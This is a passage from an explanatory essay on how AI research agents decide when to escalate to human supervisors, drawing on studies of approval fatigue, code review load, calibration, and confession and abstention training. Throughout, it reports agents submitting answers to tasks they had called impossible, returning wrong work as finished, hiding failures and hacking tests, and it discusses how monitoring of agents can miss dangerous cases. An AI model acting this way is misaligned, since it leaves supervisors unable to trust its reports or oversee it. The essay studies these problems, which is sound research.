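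Anthropic published its own figures later in September. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records such as Slack messages. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

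*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition of "Leads", level AL4, as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects and approves. A task can meet this definition whether or not the agent asked good questions, so the index measures how much work people delegate, not escalation.

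Both companies measured themselves, using records that outsiders can't inspect. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that neither company measures whether its staff understand the agents' work. Someone may intervene because she has found a flaw in the code, or just because the program crashed and she wants the agent to try again. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. If many researchers work this way, they will intervene less often even if the agents make as many mistakes as before.

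### What approval requests cost

Claude Code's original default settings required the user to approve every command and every file change. A fixed rule triggered these requests, so they cannot be used to assess the agent's judgment. But like needless escalations, they took up the user's attention for work that was mostly fine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

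In August 2026, Anthropic switched most of its plans to auto mode, in which software decides whether to stop an action. One reason Anthropic gives in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* is that users approve 97% of requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% figure alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that people in Anthropic's test blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them worse, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, so it had an interest in this result.

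The classifier's success may not carry over to research, because a false lemma can look just like a true one, while a command that deletes a database is recognizable from its text. Willison, a software developer, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

People seem to read larger requests more carefully. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A good escalation, which explains what the research agent tried and where it got stuck, is more like a plan than a request to run a command. A supervisor would probably read a few of these a day with care, but she might not if the agent had already sent her fifty trivial questions.

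There is less evidence on how much the interruptions slow down work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that someone who has to approve each step can't start a large task and walk away. The agent therefore sits idle whenever that person is busy elsewhere. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. If the approval requests caused the whole difference, they would reduce users' output by a fifth.

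The true effect is probably smaller, because these users chose auto mode and may have been more productive to begin with. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that developers at a software company who adopted AI tools early had been completing far more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted the tools.

### Reviewers with twice the work

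He and colleagues mainly studied what happened when that company tried to double its output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
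|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that pull requests without any human comment quadrupled.

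These reviews are checks of finished work, not escalations, so they correspond to r in the span formula. A supervisor who responds to missed escalations by checking everything may, like these reviewers, soon check most of it only superficially. The *Queue & AI* model of a congested reviewer predicts this too.

After the announcement, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

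He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. Much of the lost review may therefore have been unnecessary. But these measures don't capture security incidents, hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. They would be even less informative in research, where a false result can stand for years before anyone tries to build on it.

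Open-source projects show a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI-related code from 224 organizations and found that the typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, human review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on the others. These declines are roughly what one would expect if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before.

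*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, finds that most pull requests by people working with AI close without an explicit review. Contributors who don't own the code get theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

### Why a low referral rate is ambiguous

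An agent that rarely escalates may be very capable, or it may return many wrong results as finished work. The three hypothetical agents below each escalate 10% of their problems.

| | Problems it can solve | Unsolvable problems it keeps | Solvable problems it escalates | Referral rate | Wrong results, as share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable, perfect judgment | 90% | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
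| Less capable, misses half its escalations | 80% | 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Less capable, escalates the wrong problems | 80% | 100% | 12.5% | 10% | 20% |

A log that records only when agents stop can't distinguish among three agents that interrupt their supervisors equally often. The worst of them interrupts only with problems it could have solved.

The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents for dangerous behavior. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. So few could mean very little goes wrong, or that the automated review dismisses cases a person would have found serious.

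Records are more useful when they include outcomes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If interventions had fallen only because the agent was hiding more of its failures, the success rate should not have risen. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a failure it didn't recognize would count as a success.

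A supervisor can get better evidence by checking a random sample of the results her agents return as finished. If a share w of them is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n checks is

1 − (1 − w)^n

Bodkin and colleagues use this arithmetic to plan audits of whether staff understand their agents' work, but it also applies to wrong results. One in nine of the second agent's finished results is wrong, so 20 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If only one in a hundred were wrong, the same chance would require about 230 checks, each good enough to recognize an error. That may be practical for short programs, but it is hardly possible for proofs that each take a referee a day.

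She could also start from known errors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies trace how much human and automated review each known defect received. To study escalation, she would also check whether the agent had expressed any doubt before submitting the work, as Claude sometimes did on HiL-Bench. This takes less work than random checks, but it misses undiscovered errors.

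None of these checks would reveal needless escalations. To count those, she would have to let the agent finish some of the problems it escalated, as experimenters do.

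## Experiments that try to improve escalation

Kirmayr and colleagues suspected that agents leave their failures unmentioned because training rewards a plausible answer more than an open admission. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for this explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that language models, like students in exams, guess because a blank answer earns no points. If so, developers could improve escalation by changing what they reward. Researchers have also tried simpler remedies, such as different instructions. A supervisor would want to know whether a remedy helps an agent tell the problems it can solve from those it can't, or just lowers its confidence in everything.

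### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so it should guess. If each wrong answer costs a point, the same guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so it should abstain. With a chance of success p and a penalty L for each error, answering beats abstaining only if

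p > L / (1 + L)

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75%, the same as when an error costs four times as much as an escalation. (A wrong answer scores four points less than a right one, and "I don't know" scores one point less.)

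Kalai and colleagues prove that without a penalty for wrong answers, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, from which the coding tests used by Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues were derived. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

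Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example of how accuracy scores can mislead developers into choosing a model that guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

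Grading explains why models guess when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of falsehoods to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can reduce these errors, for example by teaching the model to abstain, but accuracy tests then penalize abstaining.

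This account is plausible, but the proof only covers what a perfect test-taker would do. A direct test would train the same model under both kinds of grading and compare how often it abstains. The account explains well why Claude Opus 4.6 submitted answers to tasks it had called impossible, but it explains less well why Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers gave failed code a high chance of success when the researchers asked them for a probability. An honest low number would have carried no penalty in that case.

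### Telling a model what errors cost

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They tested this on SimpleQA with four since-replaced models, comparing prompts that didn't mention the penalty for wrong answers with prompts that stated an equivalent rule, which gave partial credit for abstaining. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5.

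Abstaining at random would have moved these scores towards zero. Since the scores rose, the models probably withheld more wrong answers than right ones. This suggests that they could identify some of their likely errors but didn't act on this until the prompt gave them a reason to. The models still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

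DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action carried four times the penalty of an escalation, and varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The prompt again stated the expected accuracy, so the models should have escalated whenever that figure was below 75%.

| Share of right decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
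| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen's escalation decisions improved only when it used reasoning and the prompt included the cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju explain that reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its decisions were no better overall. When the prompt also included the cost, Qwen could weigh the chance of error against it.

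The models got better at applying a threshold to an accuracy figure supplied in the prompt, so these gains don't reflect better self-knowledge. Even with that figure, Qwen still chose wrongly about one time in five. A research supervisor usually can't supply such a figure.

### Reviewers told to find faults

A supervisor can also change how an agent checks its work. In a variant of their experiment, Kaddour and colleagues instructed the reviewing session to look for unhandled cases, gaps and other problems in each finished code change before estimating its chance of success.

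One task was to make a library website return an additional identifier for books. The attempted one-line change failed. The ordinary reviewer had considered it sensible and estimated an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer had followed the data further, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and estimated 25%.

This table compares the two reviews over all 100 tasks. The last two columns show how far the average estimate fell when the reviewer looked for faults.

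| | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, fault-finding | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, fault-finding | Fall for changes that worked | Fall for changes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

Calibration improved for all three models. But GPT's confidence fell by about as much for good changes as for bad ones, so its new estimates were no better at distinguishing the two. The rescaling described in the first section also improved GPT's calibration far more than fault-finding did. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for the failures, which is what a supervisor needs, but the differences aren't statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). It's therefore unclear whether fault-finding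 helps distinguish failures from successes at all. All three models remained overconfident. Claude's average estimate was still 47%, against an actual success rate of 27%.

Despite GPT's result, the instruction to look for faults can still be useful in research. A supervisor may have too few past results to rescale the percentages, but she can ask for faults from the first day. A list of specific suspected faults would help her check the work even if the accompanying percentage is wrong. Fault-finding cost 52 cents a task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review, which is trivial next to the cost of an hour of her time.

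Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining the estimate made before the work with the usual one made after it. For GPT, taking the lower of the two improved the ECE to 0.32 but gave an AUROC of only 0.57. Taking the higher gave the best AUROC of any method they tried with GPT, 0.68, but also the worst ECE, 0.44. The same pattern appeared with Claude but not with Gemini. With 100 tasks this could be chance, but it illustrates why a supervisor shouldn't choose a method by its calibration.

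### Training a model to follow the cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example subtracted the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1, the cost of an escalation. If the accuracy is 85% and an error costs ten times as much as an escalation, the expected cost of acting is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so the model should escalate.

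The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and online comments, at six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right decision in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. It also scored 100% on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. This shows that it had learnt a procedure and not just which loans to escalate, though the test used the same six cost ratios as the training.

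When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the share of right decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the trained model judged its chances. A model that always claims to be 80% accurate will act at a cost ratio of 2 and escalate at 8 or more, and a wide range of true accuracies would lead to the same decisions at those ratios. At a ratio of 4, where the 75% threshold is close to the invented figures, the trained model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it the rule but nothing about its own competence. In research, where nobody supplies the figure, a model trained this way would give its supervisor neat calculations based on invented numbers, which she might trust too much.

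### Rewarding good questions

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, trained a model to ask better questions using reinforcement learning on their tasks with planted gaps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. Ask-F1, their combined score for recall and precision, comes only at the end of a task and gives little guidance about individual questions, so they broke it into parts. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received up to 1 point, in proportion to the share of the gaps it had found.

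These numbers imply a price for the supervisor's time. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. If a question has a chance s of hitting a new gap, it pays to ask when

0.55s > 0.1(1 − s)

which means when s is above about 15%. The reward therefore favors asking even if five questions in six are irrelevant. That may suit a cheap simulated human, but a supervisor with forty agents would want a larger penalty.

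The researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3 32B on 120 coding tasks and tested it on 30 others, and separately did the same with database tasks. In both cases, recall, precision and the pass rate improved on the test tasks, although the reward never depended on solving the task. Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other kind, but by less. With only 30 test tasks of each kind, solving one more task raises the pass rate by more than three percentage points, so the direction of these gains is more informative than their size.

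Precision rose along with recall, so the model probably hadn't just become more willing to ask, which could explain a rise in recall alone. This is the best sign in any of these training experiments that a model got better at judging when to ask. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learnt to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. It may also have learnt to phrase its questions in the specific way that the simulated human requires, which would raise both measures and carry over between coding and databases.

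Every HiL-Bench task has gaps in its specification, so an agent trained on these tasks never sees one where it should ask no questions. Including complete tasks would test more directly whether the agent asks needless questions. The training also deals with missing information rather than problems that are too hard for the agent. To train an agent in the same way to hand over those problems, a developer would need to know which ones it would fail. The developer could learn this only by letting the agent try problems whose answers somebody can check.

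### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also reward a model for the accuracy of its stated confidence. Kaddour and colleagues cite Damani and colleagues (2025), who added calibration rewards to reinforcement learning. A simple reward of this kind could depend on y, which is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and q, the chance of success the agent states.

reward = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score from earlier. An agent with a true chance of success p gets the highest average reward, p², by stating q = p. If its chance is 30%, it averages 0.09 by stating 30% and −0.27 by stating 90%. Without the y at the front, an agent could get the highest possible reward by failing on purpose and stating 0%.

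In principle, this rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Agent A from the first section, which solves half its tasks and always states 80%, would receive an average reward of 0.16. Stating 50% every time would raise that to 0.25 without making the agent any more useful. Telling its successes from its failures perfectly would raise it to 0.5. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from discrimination, but calibration is much easier to learn because the agent only has to lower the one number it always states.

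A drop in calibration error after such training could reflect either kind of improvement, so a supervisor would need the AUROC before and after. After training, the small agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* were good at predicting which tasks they would fail, but much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail.

Kalai and colleagues suggest asking a model the same questions with different stated confidence thresholds, such as 50%, 75% and 90%, and comparing how often it answers and how often it is right. The model doesn't have to state a probability. They call good performance on this test "behavioral calibration". A supervisor wants something similar from an agent, which should escalate more when she says that errors would be serious.

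### Training models to admit failures

Andersen's auditors kept consulting work because they would have lost most of the income by referring it. OpenAI has tried training a model so that it loses nothing by admitting a fault. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" that OpenAI scores only for honesty. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, admitting to hacking a test or violating an instruction increases the reward. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers used this method in about a quarter of GPT-5's training for the experiment.

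Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare the confession method to an anonymous tip line where the informant also keeps the proceeds of the offence. They hypothesize that this will produce the most honest reports. OpenAI's tests give the hypothesis some support, since confessions made misbehavior much easier to see in situations designed to provoke it.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, a confession also covers what the model was uncertain about. Confessions could therefore help when an agent notices a problem but doesn't act on it. One of Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted an unchanged method as "just a lottery", and having to confess would have given it a reason to tell somebody. Confessions are less likely to help when an agent has missed its own error, because an agent that believes its false proof is correct can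 honestly report that it is.

The reward is also harder to apply to doubts than to misconduct. OpenAI can check a confession about a broken instruction against what the model did. To reward "I am not sure about step seven", it would have to find out whether the model was unsure, or at least whether step seven is wrong. A confession also comes after the work, so it can't stop an agent from spending six hours on a hopeless approach. It would mainly help the supervisor decide which finished results to check first.

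### Predictors outside the agent

An agent needn't judge itself if a separate program can predict its failures. The simplest such program runs the agent twice and compares the answers. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by having each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers were consistent, and abstain if they weren't.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers with the check | Wrong answers with the check |
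|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but only about a seventh of its right ones. It removed a third of Claude's wrong answers. All four models became less accurate because the check also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

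If research agents did as well as GPT-5 here and could solve 80% of their problems, as in the earlier illustration, the supervisor could direct about 40 of them, compared with about 15 at an AUROC of 0.62. She would still unknowingly receive wrong answers to 6% of all problems.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a finer version of this idea. A program samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

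H = −Σ s_i ln s_i

where s_i is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all agree, H is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3. High values suggest that the model is making something up. The method is meant to work on new questions whose answers people might not know, which is the situation of most research supervisors.

Comparing repeated attempts detects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. A model that has the wrong date for a battle will give the same wrong date ten times. The GPT models applied their wrong beliefs consistently on HiL-Bench, so their repeated attempts would probably agree too. Proofs of twelve pages are also much harder to compare than trivia answers, although a supervisor would want to know if one agent proved a conjecture and another disproved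 it.

Other predictors, such as Shaikh's program and the method that looks up similar attempts on AppWorld, learn from past attempts. The researchers measured both by AUROC, so lower confidence alone can't explain the good results. Kalai and colleagues also mention earlier findings that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, carry information about whether it is right. Outsiders can't read these activations in most commercial models.

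Kaddour and colleagues suggest training dedicated verifiers on records of agents' work, but they say the main difficulty is that this requires many attempts labeled as successes or failures. For research, that means either paying experts to label them or using a substitute measure that may miss important errors.

### Problems harder than those in training

Escalation matters most on problems harder than the ones an agent usually solves, but these experiments offer little evidence about such problems. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested their trained model on a new subject, and Elfeki and colleagues tested theirs on new tasks and a different kind of work. Neither team made the test problems harder than the training problems.

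A developer can mark an attempt as a success or failure only if someone can check it, so agents learn about failure mostly from problems with tests or known answers. Failures on these problems often have visible signs, such as an error message or a program that never finishes. An agent may learn to escalate when it sees those signs but still return a false proof, which has none of them.

An agent's competence also changes with its tools and budget. ProofCouncil runs mainly on the same model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but it could solve at least two First Proof problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could not. A predictor that had learnt ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's limits perfectly would have made ProofCouncil hand those problems over. Developers would have to repeat the training, or at least the recalibration, whenever they changed the model or the software around it.

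Researchers could test for both problems with fairly little work by training an agent on the easier part of a benchmark, testing it on the hardest part, and then testing it again with a larger budget. If its AUROC stayed about as high on the hardest part, that would be much better evidence that it would do well in research than a high score on more tasks like those it had trained on.
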